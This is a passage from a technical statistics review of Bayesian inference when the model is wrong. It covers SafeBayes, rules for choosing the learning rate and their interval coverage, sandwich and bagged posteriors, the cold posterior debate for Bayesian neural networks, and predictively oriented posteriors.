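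In the main experiment with a wrong model, both versions of SafeBayes soon settled on the correct four inputs. They needed about twice as many observations to reach a given squared error as they did when the model was correct, which is about the best one can expect with so many uninformative points. Allowing 100 inputs instead of 50 made hardly any difference, unlike with standard Bayes. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

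Grünwald and van Ommen also used a single model with all 50 inputs. SafeBayes again did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong. More surprisingly, it also had a lower squared error when the model was correct, because the prior allowed for coefficients with about 1,000 times the variance of the real ones. When they drew the true coefficients from the prior instead, standard Bayes was at least as good as any other method. SafeBayes then usually chose a learning rate of 1/2 or 1/4 and did only slightly worse. A rate below 1 is therefore not by itself evidence that the likelihood is wrong, because a prior that is too wide can also cause it.

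In this experiment, the in-model version had the lower squared error but underestimated its accuracy. The version with drawn parameters estimated its accuracy better, but its squared error did not fall steadily with more data.

A poster by de Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen, *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, reports similar findings with other priors, fewer easy points and less noise. Across these variations, SafeBayes sometimes had much lower squared error than standard Bayes and never had much higher. But nearly all the simulations involve the same kind of misspecification, an error variance that changes with the inputs, so they provide little evidence about other kinds.

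### Generalised linear models

The reweighting argument needs a positive critical rate, and some problems have none. de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, prove that one exists for many generalised linear models. In such a model, the outcome follows an exponential family, and its mean is a function of a weighted sum of the inputs. They make three assumptions:

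- The coefficients and inputs are such that the predicted means stay within a bounded range, away from the limits of what the family allows.
- For some c > 0, the expectation of exp(c|y|) given x has an upper limit that holds for all x.
- The family contains the true mean of y at every x.

The rest of the distribution of y given x can be badly wrong. The second assumption requires the probability of outcomes beyond ±t to fall at least exponentially as t grows. Yes-or-no outcomes satisfy it automatically, but outcomes with polynomial tails, such as those from a Student's t distribution, do not. De Heide and colleagues consider this assumption necessary for their condition. They make the first mainly for mathematical convenience and suspect that the third is often unnecessary.

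For a one-parameter exponential family without inputs, the critical rate cannot exceed

(variance under the best member) / (true variance)

Suppose some counts have mean 10 and variance 30. The best Poisson distribution has mean and variance 10, so the critical rate is at most the ratio of the model's variance to the data's, which is 1/3. For normal distributions with a fixed variance, the critical rate equals this ratio. It can exceed 1 when the data vary less than the model implies, but the SafeBayes grid stops at 1.

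If the prior density is continuous and positive, then for any learning rate below the critical one, the generalised posterior approaches the best member at a speed of order (d/n) log n, where d is the number of coefficients. This is the same order as for a correct model. The theorem does not imply that standard Bayes fails in these families. With a fixed number of coefficients, standard Bayes may well recover given enough data.

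De Heide and colleagues' simulations use the Bayesian lasso, whose prior favours coefficients near zero more sharply than a normal prior does. Standard Bayes with this prior had worked adequately on Grünwald and van Ommen's original design. De Heide and colleagues made it fail by using sines and cosines of a single input, again with half the points at (0, 0). With 50 observations and a basis of order 101, standard Bayes fitted the noise, while η = 0.25 gave a nearly flat curve. At η = 0.25, the variance of the averaged forecast was also almost constant, as it is for every member of the model family. In a related run, the squared error of standard Bayes at first grew with the sample size. The horseshoe, another popular prior for such problems, also did badly.

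However, the true curve in this design is zero everywhere, and the prior is centred on zero. A method that ignored the data would predict the mean perfectly, so the design favours slow learning. This objection applies less to Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, because four of its coefficients are not zero.

The logistic regression simulation is even weaker evidence. For each case, de Heide and colleagues drew a hidden normal variable with mean zero, independently of the 25 inputs, and set both it and the first input to zero in about half the cases. The probability of y = 1 was a logistic function of the hidden variable. A learning rate of 0.125, fixed in advance, gave a clearly lower log loss than standard Bayes. But because the hidden variable is symmetric around zero, the probability of y = 1 is one half at every value of the inputs. Logistic regression with all coefficients equal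 to zero describes this exactly, so the conditional family is correct. The lower rate helped because it kept the coefficients near zero, where the prior is centered, and not because it corrected for a wrong model.

The real data are the Seattle temperatures and London air pollution measurements from de Heide's earlier work. For Seattle, the model learned from 300 days of 2011 and predicted the other 65. For London, it learned from hourly nitrogen dioxide levels in early 2013 and 2014 and predicted the levels for the same weeks of 2015. SafeBayes chose a learning rate below 1 in both cases. The table gives the mean squared prediction errors.

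| | Horseshoe | Standard Bayesian lasso | Lasso with SafeBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, maximum temperature (°C²) | 6.53 | 6.16 | 6.04 |
| London, nitrogen dioxide (ppm²) | 1,169 | 1,201 | 1,142 |

De Heide and colleagues describe this as clearly better performance. The error was 2% lower than the standard lasso's in Seattle and 5% lower in London, but the paper gives no margins of error. These gains are much smaller than those in the simulations, where standard Bayes had up to three times the best possible squared error.

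### Computing cost

SafeBayes needs a new posterior for every observation and every rate on the grid, so 300 observations and 25 rates require 7,500 posteriors. This is manageable when the posterior has a formula, as in the normal linear model, but most models need a simulation for each posterior. De Heide and colleagues call the algorithm very slow and say a faster version or an alternative is needed. They suggest cross-validation, but nobody had yet established that it finds a rate below the critical one. Grünwald and van Ommen found that, for squared-error prediction, choosing η by cross-validation worked well when they scored it by squared error and terribly when they scored it by log loss.

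The total score can also depend on the order of the observations. That order is arbitrary for independent data, so two analysts who sort the same data differently may choose different learning rates.

### A posterior that depends on its use

Grünwald and van Ommen state in their technical report that standard Bayes is fine for anyone interested only in log loss. They recommend SafeBayes for squared error and for judging how large that error is. Two analysts with the same model family, prior and data could then get different posteriors because they have different goals. Someone who regards a posterior as a state of belief will find this hard to accept, since beliefs should not depend on how they will be used. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that the point needs discussion.

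One reply is that the posterior over a wrong family is not a literal belief about which member is true. The two analysts also disagree less than it seems. Both would like to find the member with the lowest expected log loss, but the analyst who needs only a low log loss does not have to find it.

Choosing η from the data also gives up some of the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues require. With a fixed η, the posterior from earlier data can serve as the prior for later data. But new data may change the η that SafeBayes chooses, and the analyst must then return to the original prior and reweight all the data. Even a fixed η other than 1 breaks the usual product rule for predictions. The forecast probability that two future outcomes both occur generally differs from the probability of the first times the probability of the second after updating on the first.

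SafeBayes is also not designed to give intervals the right width. Take again the normal family with variance fixed at 1, a flat prior on the mean and data with variance 4. The posterior is centred on the sample mean at every η, so the in-model scores are all equal and the tie is broken by choosing η = 1. The average loss of a parameter drawn from the posterior also includes a term 1/(2ηm) after m observations, which is smallest at η = 1. Both versions therefore choose η = 1, although the posterior for the mean has the right width only at η = 1/4. Other rules for choosing η, which *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares with SafeBayes, target the width directly.

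## Corrections to the width of intervals, and how rules for the learning rate compare

An analyst might lower the learning rate to make the posterior concentrate around the best member of the family or to give its intervals their nominal coverage. These aims can require different rates. In the earlier normal example, where the model's variance is 1 and the data's is 4, the interval for the mean has the right width only at a rate of 1/4. A rate of 0.01 is low enough for the posterior to concentrate but makes the interval five times too wide.

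### Rules that match information or coverage

Holmes and Walker, who had worked with Bissiri on the optimisation view of the posterior, proposed a rule in 2017 based on how much an observation changes the analyst's beliefs. They measure this change by the squared difference between the slopes of the log posterior and the log prior, averaged over the prior. Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies the difference in slopes by η, and so the information by η². Holmes and Walker choose η so that a real observation brings as much information, on average, as an ordinary update would if the fitted model were true:

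η = √(expected information under the fitted model / average information in the data)

Both quantities under the root are evaluated at η = 1. In the normal model, if the prior has variance v and the correct mean, they are 1 + v and 4 + v. The rule therefore gives an η of at least 1/2, which approaches 1 as the prior widens, but the right width requires η = 1/4. A nominal 95% interval would cover the mean between 67% and 83% of the time.

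Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2019) match the posterior to a bootstrap instead. The analyst gives the observations random weights, finds the θ with the highest weighted likelihood, and repeats this many times. In large samples, these values of θ vary with the sandwich covariance H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, where H is the curvature of the expected log loss and J is the variance of the score. The generalised posterior has covariance H⁻¹/(ηn). The rule equates the traces (the sums of the diagonal entries) of the two inverse covariances:

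η = tr(HJ⁻¹H) / tr(H)

With one parameter this is H/J, which gives the correct 1/4 in the example.

Syring and Martin (2019) target coverage directly:

1. Draw many new data sets by resampling the observations with replacement.
2. Compute a 95% credible region from each, using a trial value of η.
3. Count how many regions contain θ̂, the maximum likelihood estimate from the original data, which stands in for the pseudo-true parameter.
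4. Raise η if more than 95% of them do, lower it if fewer do, and repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

The coarsened posterior of Miller and Dunson (2019) has a different purpose. Ordinary Bayes conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. Miller and Dunson condition on the model having produced data close to the observed data. If they measure closeness by KL divergence and give the unknown tolerance an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a generalised posterior with

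η = α / (α + n)

The n observations then count as nα/(α + n) observations, always fewer than α. The analyst sets α by judging how far the real process is from the family. In the earlier example, where the coin is fair but the analyst allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads, odds of 4¹⁰⁰ to 1 are common after 10,000 tosses. With α = 100, they shrink to about 4 to 1. But the coarsened posterior stops narrowing as data accumulate, so its intervals eventually become much wider than the sampling error of the estimate.

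### How the rules compare

Wu and Martin's *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* tests SafeBayes and the other three data-driven rules on simulated data. In the normal model with the wrong variance, intervals from SafeBayes and the Holmes–Walker rule fell further below 95% coverage as the mismatch grew, while intervals from the other two rules stayed close to 95%.

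The regression tests had four coefficients. In one test, the error's standard deviation was 0.01 for the lowest 5% of values of the first input, 0.1 for the middle 90% and 1 for the highest 5%, although the model assumed it was constant. Another used heavy-tailed errors from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% regions for all four coefficients together, over 1,000 data sets.

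| Rule | Average η, changing variance, n = 100 | Coverage, changing variance, n = 100 | Coverage, changing variance, n = 400 | Coverage, heavy tails, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 84% | 97% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 81% | 96% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 69% | 81% |
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 95% | 97% |

By this measure SafeBayes did well with heavy tails and when the error variance changed only mildly, but badly when it changed a lot. The errors in the estimated coefficients were nearly the same under all four rules, because the learning rate mainly changes the width of the posterior.

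Wu and Martin tried a harder problem, estimating how much a medical measurement must improve before patients are more likely than not to report feeling better. They fitted a logistic regression to data that followed a different response curve. In the most misspecified version, coverage fell from 73–75% with 100 patients to 23–29% with 400, whichever learning-rate rule they used, because the posterior was settling on the wrong threshold. With 400 patients, the typical error was about 0.5, but the intervals extended only about 0.35 on each side, and more data would narrow them further.

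Wu and Martin solved this problem by building a generalised posterior from the share of patients that a threshold misclassifies, instead of from the log loss. That share is smallest at the threshold they wanted to estimate. With 400 patients, coverage was 95–97% under the Syring–Martin rule but only 59–62% under SafeBayes. The SafeBayes learning rates stayed near 1, while in the mildest version the Syring–Martin rate fell from 0.50 with 100 patients to 0.29 with 400.

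The Syring–Martin rule has an advantage in this comparison because it is designed to target coverage. Martin, who co-wrote the comparison, also helped design the rule. Wu and Martin acknowledge that the rule's success is unsurprising and that it had no formal proof of valid coverage.

### Why one rate cannot correct every direction

No single rate could correct both standard errors in the Los Angeles regression, and Jewson notes that this limitation is general. To see how the rules behave in such cases, suppose each observation has two independent coordinates with unknown means. The model sets both variances to 1, but the true variances are 4 and 1/4. The first mean needs a rate of 1/4 and the second a rate of 4. The table shows the large-sample coverage of nominal 95% intervals for each mean.

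| Choice of η | η | Mean of the coordinate with variance 4 | Mean of the coordinate with variance 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the first mean | 0.25 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Syring and Martin, for a joint region | 0.38 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Standard Bayes | 1 | 67% | 99.99% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.13 | 50% | 99.3% |
| Correct for the second mean | 4 | 38% | 95% |

The Lyddon rule makes the worse interval even worse because it matches a sum of precisions, to which the coordinate with variance 1/4 contributes 4 and the other only 1/4. The same heavy weight on low-variance coordinates probably explains its high learning rates in the regression with changing variance. The Syring–Martin rule gives the joint region the right coverage, but the interval for the first mean is still too narrow and the interval for the second is more than three times too wide.

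### Corrections with more than one number

The most direct correction replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on θ̂ with the sandwich covariance. Müller (2013) showed that, in large samples, decisions about the pseudo-true parameter generally have a lower average loss over repeated data sets when they are based on this sandwich posterior rather than the ordinary one. In the example with two coordinates, the sandwich posterior gives the means the correct variances, 4/n and 1/(4n). The correction discards the prior and any skewness in the posterior, which matters more when data are scarce.

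Curvature adjustment, which Jewson attributes in this setting to Giummolè and colleagues (2019), keeps the prior and changes the log-likelihood by stretching or squeezing it around its peak. The analyst evaluates the likelihood at

θ̂ + C(θ − θ̂), with C chosen so that CᵀHC = HJ⁻¹H

C multiplies distances from the peak by 1/2 in the first coordinate and by 2 in the second. A value of the first mean that is 0.4 from the peak therefore gets the likelihood the model assigns at 0.2, which doubles that mean's posterior standard deviation.

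Frazier and colleagues (2023) avoid the need to find C. They replace the log-likelihood with

−(n/2) g(θ)ᵀ Ĵ⁻¹ g(θ)

where g(θ) is the average score in the sample and Ĵ is the estimated variance of the score. Near the peak, g(θ) is approximately −H(θ − θ̂), so the inverse covariance of the posterior is nHJ⁻¹H, as required. In the normal model with data variance 4, g(θ) is the sample mean minus θ, and the posterior variance is 4/n. All three corrections rely on an estimate of J, which is unreliable if there are many parameters and few observations. They also leave the centre of the posterior where it was, so they would not have helped with the wrong threshold in Wu and Martin's logistic regression.

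### Bagged posteriors

Another approach is to let resampling supply the missing variation. The bagged posterior, whose large-sample behaviour Huggins and Miller worked out, is the average of the posteriors from many bootstrap data sets, each with M observations. According to Fan and colleagues, its covariance in large samples is

(H⁻¹ + H⁻¹JH⁻¹) / M

The first term is the width of each posterior, and the second comes from how much their centres move between bootstrap data sets. With M = n, the total is always larger than the sandwich covariance, so the intervals are wide enough but usually too wide. In the normal model with data variance 4, the bagged variance is 5/n instead of 4/n, and coverage is 97%. If the model is correct, the bagged variance is twice what it should be.

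A larger M makes the intervals narrower. To match the sandwich variance for one quantity, the analyst computes its ordinary posterior variance v and its bagged variance v* with M = n, and then sets

M = n × v* / (v* − v)

This gives 1.25n if the data have variance 4, 2n if the model is correct and 5n if the data have variance 1/4. A single M therefore cannot give every parameter's interval exactly the right width, but the analyst can use a different M for each quantity of interest.

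Bagging requires 50 to 100 posteriors, which is expensive if each needs a long simulation. Fan and colleagues therefore replace each one with a mean-field approximation, which treats the parameters as independent and is much faster to compute. A single mean-field approximation loses all correlations between parameters. Averaging over bootstrap data sets restores them, because the centres of the approximations move together. The covariance becomes

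(H̃⁻¹ + H⁻¹JH⁻¹) / M

where H̃ contains only the diagonal entries of H. With M = n, the covariances between parameters match the sandwich, but the variances are too large.

Fan and colleagues recommend halving these variances if the model is correct, because they say the two terms have equal diagonals. But the diagonals are equal only if the parameters are uncorrelated. In their own example, a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation 0.5, the first term contributes 0.75 and the second 1. Halving the total gives a variance of 0.875 instead of 1, so the corrected intervals are slightly too narrow.

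If the approximation also covers hidden variables, the posterior can be centered on the wrong value. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the data come from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means θ and −θ and variance 1, and the approximation assigns each observation to one of the two. The estimate of θ is then the average absolute value of the data, which approaches 1.17 when the true θ is 1. Bagging can give the posterior the right width, but it can't move the center from 1.17 to 1.

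Fan and colleagues also tested predictions from small neural networks that assumed normal errors when the real errors had heavier tails. In six settings, nominal 95% prediction intervals from the ordinary mean-field approximation contained 92.9–93.8% of the outcomes. With bagging, they contained 94.6–95.7%. The correction was small because the original intervals' coverage was already close to 95%. Coverage was measured on the original data, so the test gives little information about coverage for new observations.

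In the sparse regression tests, bagging lowered the error in 15 of 16 comparisons, but error here means the distance from the least-squares estimate, not from the true coefficients.

### Predictions with a lot of data

A well-chosen learning rate can correct an interval for θ and still leave the forecasts almost unchanged. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that in large samples the averaged forecast is nearly the same for every rate between any two fixed positive limits, because at each of these rates it approaches the plug-in forecast from the maximum likelihood estimate. The proof allows the model to be wrong, but it requires that the posterior concentrates around the best member and that forecasts change smoothly with θ near it.

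In the normal model with variance fixed at 1, for example, the forecast's variance is 1 + 1/(ηn), so the learning rate η affects only a term that vanishes as n grows. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that changing the learning rate cannot fix a forecast that is badly calibrated because the model is wrong.

A later proposal by Wu and Martin also raises the members' own predictive densities to the power η. If the data have variance 4, setting η = 1/4 and normalising suitably gives each member's forecast a variance of 4, and the averaged forecast from 100 observations has the correct variance of 4.04.

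Choosing the best learning rate for prediction is also unstable. In simulations with a normal model, McLatchie and colleagues chose η by cross-validation on log loss. With little data, the chosen value was mostly either zero, which ignores the data, or infinity, which gives the plug-in forecast. The researchers warn against using the plug-in forecast by default. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, five tosses have a 1% chance of all being tails. After five tails, the plug-in forecast gives heads a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite when heads appears. A finite learning rate with an ordinary prior avoids this.

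These results are compatible with the benefits of SafeBayes in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, because standard Bayes did badly there before its posterior had concentrated. The theorem does not cover coarsened posteriors either, since they never concentrate.

A learning rate η chosen from the data can also move outside the theorem's range as the sample grows. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated a regression that omits an input with a coefficient of 1, using sample sizes of 100, 1,000 and 5,000. SafeBayes and ordinary cross-validation on squared error chose rates that approached a constant. Cross-validation on the log loss of the averaged forecast chose rates that fell roughly as 1/n.

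The likely reason is that the omitted input doubles the error variance from 1 to 2, while the model fixes it at 1. Uncertainty about the coefficients can supply the missing variance only if ηn stays around 1. The posterior then stops narrowing, much like a coarsened posterior, which widens the forecast but overstates the uncertainty about the coefficients. Ray and colleagues prove that the usual normal approximation to the posterior still holds if η falls more slowly than 1/n, but can fail if η falls at the rate 1/n. For the posterior mean to behave like the maximum likelihood estimate, η must fall more slowly than 1/√n.

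### The dispute over neural networks

The advice to lower the learning rate met an apparent counterexample in 2020. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied Bayesian neural networks, which have a prior and a posterior over the network's weights. They used posteriors of the form

p(θ | D, T) ∝ [p(θ) p(D | θ)]^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. A temperature of 1/10 corresponds to a learning rate of 10, except that it also raises the prior to the tenth power. Posteriors with T below 1 are called cold.

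For a network that classified small photographs, accuracy and log loss both improved markedly at temperatures below 1/10. Even at 1/10,000, the network predicted better than at T = 1 and better than a single conventionally trained network. For a network that judged film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, both Bayesian networks did worse than conventionally trained ones. But when Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the model, T = 1 was best. They also found that several earlier papers had used cold posteriors without drawing much attention to it, and that one had done so because of a programming mistake.

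One early explanation, from Aitchison's *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), was that the likelihood is wrong in an unusual direction, because it assumes noisier labels than standard image collections contain. The creators of these collections kept images whose labels were clear. If S people must independently agree on a label before an image is included, the likelihood of that label is p(y | x, θ)^S, which is a learning rate of S. The correct rate is also above 1 in the normal example where the data vary less than the model implies. As the theory predicts, the benefit of cold posteriors disappeared and then reversed when Aitchison added noise to the labels. Wilson and Izmailov, in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), likewise found the result unsurprising and consistent with Bayesian principles.

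Izmailov and colleagues disputed the finding in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They reported near-optimal predictions at T = 1 and attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Nabarro and colleagues later found that the effect can persist even when the model treats the copies in a principled way. Fortuin and colleagues found that changing the prior on the weights could also weaken the effect.

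*The fine print on tempered posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) notes that many of these explanations assume a correct likelihood would make tempering unnecessary. That assumption can fail when the posterior is only approximate. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cold posterior can help in linear regression even when the prior and likelihood are both correct. The mean-field approximation understates overall uncertainty about the parameters, but overstates the average uncertainty of predictions at inputs like those in the training data.

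For example, suppose two inputs are always equal in 100 observations, with an average square of 1. With an error variance of 1 and a standard normal prior, the exact posterior gives the predicted mean at (1, 1) a variance of 0.010, while the mean-field approximation gives it 0.020. At (1, −1), which is unlike anything in the data, the exact variance is 2 and the approximation still gives 0.020. Lowering T to about 1/2 corrects the first variance, but correcting the second would take a T of about 100, so, as with the learning rate, no single value corrects both directions.

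*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), the most recent comparison, also finds that the approximation matters. It tested seven approximation methods with four kinds of prior on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The kind of prior hardly mattered. Cold posteriors helped mean-field methods considerably and had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the best single network. They made less difference to methods that train several networks and push them apart.

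The effect appeared without augmentation, so augmentation cannot be its only cause. But Cheng and colleagues kept the priors' settings fixed and did not test the clean-label explanation, so it remains open. The large-sample theorem does not settle the matter either, since McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks never meet its conditions. Cold posteriors also did better in *Priors Matter* (2025), which studies networks that learn to play simple games by trial and error, starting with very little data.

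For practical work, Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the approximation method first, then tuning the temperature on held-out data, before putting effort into choosing among simple priors.

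## Posteriors fitted to the predictive mixture

Most of the repairs so far are still designed to find the best single member of the family. An analyst who only needs good forecasts can look for the best mixture of members instead. For the coin with a real bias of 0.6, the standard posterior ends up with almost all its weight on 0.4, but a mixture with equal weights on 0.4 and 0.8 would forecast heads with the correct probability of 0.6.

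The optimisation view of the posterior shows what has to change. Let q be a distribution over the parameter values. The standard posterior is the q that minimises

Σ E_q[−log p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(q, prior)

and the alternative minimises

Σ −log E_q[p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(q, prior)

Both objectives have the same penalty for moving away from the prior. The standard objective computes a log loss for each parameter value, then averages the losses under q. This average is never lower than the smallest loss, so with enough data the best choice is to put all the weight on the best parameter value. The alternative averages the forecasts under q first, then computes a single log loss for the mixture, so one value's forecasts can offset errors in another's. For the coin, equal weights give an average loss of 0.766 per toss when we score the two values separately, and 0.673 when we score their mixture.

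When the candidates are a finite list of models, statisticians call this way of choosing weights stacking. *Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2024) describes its method as a continuous version of stacking.

### The normal example again

In this example, the model is the normal family with variance fixed at 1 and unknown mean θ, and the data have mean 0 and variance 4. If q is normal with mean 0 and variance v, the mixture is normal with variance 1 + v. The table gives expected log losses in nats.

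| Variance of θ under q | Members scored separately, data variance 4 | Mixture, data variance 4 | Mixture, data variance 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 3.42 | 2.27 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 2.11 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 6.92 | 2.24 | 2.03 |

Spreading θ always raises the members' average loss. But when the data have variance 4, it lowers the mixture's loss until v reaches 3, where the mixture matches the truth exactly. When the data have variance 1/4, the best choice is not to spread θ, because mixing can only add variance. The loss is then 1.04, although a forecast with the right variance would achieve 0.73.

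The next table shows how wide the fitted distributions are when the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 10, q is restricted to normal distributions, and the sample mean and variance equal the true ones.

| Data variance | Standard posterior variance, n = 100 | Standard posterior variance, n = 10,000 | Mixture-fitted variance, n = 100 | Mixture-fitted variance, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
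| 1/4 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 3.04 | 3.00 |

The standard posterior has the same width in every row. The distribution fitted to the mixture shrinks in the first two rows but settles at a variance of 3 in the last row. Lai and colleagues found the same limit in simulations and report that it does not depend on the scoring rule.

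Even when the model is correct, the mixture-fitted distribution shrinks more slowly than the Bayesian posterior. A small spread in θ hardly changes the mixture's loss, so the data constrain that spread only weakly.

### Scoring several draws at once

Objectives of this kind first appeared in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected loss on new data when predictors are drawn from a distribution q. The usual bounds concern the average loss of a single draw, and minimising them leads back to ordinary or generalised posteriors. In 2020 Andrés Masegosa developed a bound aimed at wrong models. In the same year, *PAC^m-Bayes* (2020), by Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon, proposed scoring m draws together:

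−log [(1/m) Σ p(y | θⱼ)], summed over the m draws

With m = 1 this is the standard loss, and as m grows it approaches the loss of the whole mixture. In the normal example with v = 3, it falls from 4.42 towards 2.11. The objective therefore allows a compromise between finding good parameters and a good mixture, and it comes with a guarantee on new data. In the paper's illustration, changing one line of the training code gave a misspecified neural network much better predictive uncertainty.

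### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, turned the idea into a general method. Their predictively oriented (PrO) posterior is the distribution q, out of all distributions over θ, that minimises

η Σ S(p_q, yᵢ) + KL(q, prior)

where p_q is the mixture, S is any proper score and η is the learning rate. With log loss and η = 1, this is the alternative objective above. They often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead, a bounded score that compares the forecast with the data through a smooth measure of similarity and is less sensitive to outliers.

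The PrO posterior's behavior depends on how well mixtures of the family's members can predict. McLatchie and colleagues extend Grünwald and van Ommen's distinction between benign and bad misspecification to any score. They call misspecification trivial if no mixture scores better than the best single member, and non-trivial if some mixture does. If some mixture equals the true distribution, the family allows "convex recovery", as the normal family does for data with variance 4.

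Their main theorem compares the PrO posterior with the generalised posterior for the same score, which scores each parameter separately. It assumes independent data, a convex score and average scores that converge to their expectations at the same time for all mixtures. In large samples:

- If the model is correct, any disadvantage of the PrO forecast shrinks to zero, typically at a rate of order (log n)/√n.
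- If misspecification is non-trivial, the PrO forecast is strictly better on average and approaches the best mixture.
- If the family allows convex recovery, the PrO forecast approaches the truth. With log loss, its prediction intervals then also have the right coverage.

A separate result covers trivial misspecification, where both forecasts do about as well as the best member.

The result for non-trivial misspecification also assumes that the best q has a finite KL divergence from the prior. If the prior is continuous, this excludes any q concentrated on isolated points. But under log loss, the best q for the normal family with fixed variance has this form whenever no mixture matches the true distribution. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover this case, though its conclusion probably still holds, because a q spread narrowly around those points would predict nearly as well.

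The learning rate in these theorems falls slightly faster than 1/√n, which slows learning about θ. With η = 1/√n, a correct normal model and 10,000 observations, the posterior variance of the mean θ is 0.11 instead of the standard 0.0001, so the posterior is more than 30 times as wide. The forecast loses only about 0.003 nats. The guarantee of a small loss when the model is correct therefore covers forecasts but not parameter intervals.

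### Computing the posterior

The PrO posterior has no explicit formula, because the weight of each θ depends on how well the rest of the mixture already predicts. McLatchie and colleagues approximate it with a few dozen copies of θ that move in small random steps, guided by the score of their combined forecast. Once some copies fit part of the data, the others can lower the loss more by fitting the rest, so the copies spread out. The result depends on the step size and the number of copies, which the analyst must tune.

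McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, made this easier. They showed that for a fixed number of copies m, the moving copies have an explicit joint distribution. With log loss, it is proportional to

∏ p(θⱼ) × ∏ [(1/m) Σ p(yᵢ | θⱼ)]^(ηm)

where the first product and the sum run over the copies and the second product runs over the observations. Standard simulation methods can sample from this density. Its KL divergence from the exact PrO posterior, after averaging over the copies, is at most proportional to 1/m.

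The formula resembles a mixture model with m equally weighted components and a likelihood raised to a power, which suggests a faster sampler that alternates between assigning observations to copies and updating each copy separately. On crime statistics from 85 regions of France in the 1830s, with 256 copies, this sampler produced 4,000 draws in about two minutes, while a general-purpose method took about four hours.

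### How well the forecasts do

An artificial classification problem shows why a mixture can predict well when none of its members does. The inputs are points in a square. The outcome y is always 0 in the top-left quarter, always 1 in the bottom-right quarter, and 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other two. A single logistic regression has one straight boundary. With 1,000 observations, the standard posterior concentrated on one such boundary and was overconfident in the quarters where the outcome is random. But two steep logistic curves, one separating left from right and the other top from bottom, agree in the first two quarters and disagree in the others, so their equal mixture is almost exactly right. The PrO posterior recovered this mixture.

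In a regression test, McLatchie and colleagues randomly set one coefficient to 2 or −2 for each observation. The single value that minimizes squared error is 0, which is not the coefficient for any observation. The PrO posterior put weight on both 2 and −2 and predicted better. It also predicted better when the only misspecification was heavy-tailed noise, which they class as trivial. Under log loss, however, this case is non-trivial by their own definition, because such tails make the expected likelihood ratio in the earlier condition infinite.

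The largest test on real data used a 21-parameter regression to predict the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness in several colours. The standard posterior's prediction intervals were too narrow at nominal levels above 90%. The PrO posterior's intervals had much better coverage, and its log loss on held-out data was lower.

On the French crime data, the PrO posterior predicted left-out regions significantly better than the standard posterior with as few as 16 copies. The model assumed Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean. Real counts often vary more, so a model with a free variance might also have improved the forecasts. The 2026 paper compares the PrO posterior only with the standard posterior for the Poisson model.

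The same paper studied neutrons scattered by calcium nuclei. The standard posterior's 68% prediction intervals contained only half the measurements, while the PrO posterior described the spread of the measurements better. Its values for the softness of the nuclear surface also agreed better with the range physicists usually accept.

### Tests on physical models

White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, tried a similar method on models of physical processes. They restricted q to normal distributions, used log loss and compared the results with a standard posterior under the same restriction. In one test, they fitted a straight line to 40 points from a curve. As the curve became more bent, the standard posterior's forecast shifted but hardly widened, while the prediction-oriented forecast widened enough to cover the points.

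This fit scored all 40 observations as a single vector:

−log E_q[p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ)]

A single θ must now account for the whole data set, whereas the PrO objective lets different values of θ account for different observations. In the normal example with the prior above, scoring 100 observations as a vector gives θ a posterior variance of about 0.31, whether the data have variance 1/4, 1 or 4. With 10,000 observations, it falls to about 0.03. This posterior is wider than the standard one, but it still shrinks to a point and does not reflect the error in the model's variance.

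When White and colleagues fitted the line by scoring each point separately, the sum of the two parameters' variances rose from 0.44 to 1.96. They attribute the increase to ignoring the correlations between the points' forecasts, and warn that this could harm predictions outside the range of the data.

Scoring the whole vector also took a lot of computation. The likelihood of 40 observations is close to zero for most values of θ and very large for a few, so a random sample can easily miss those few. With 100 draws, the estimated loss could be wrong by about 600%, compared with at most about 20% for the standard loss. An accurate estimate took about 10,000 draws, and the optimiser needs a new estimate at every step. This is impractical for a slow physical simulation.

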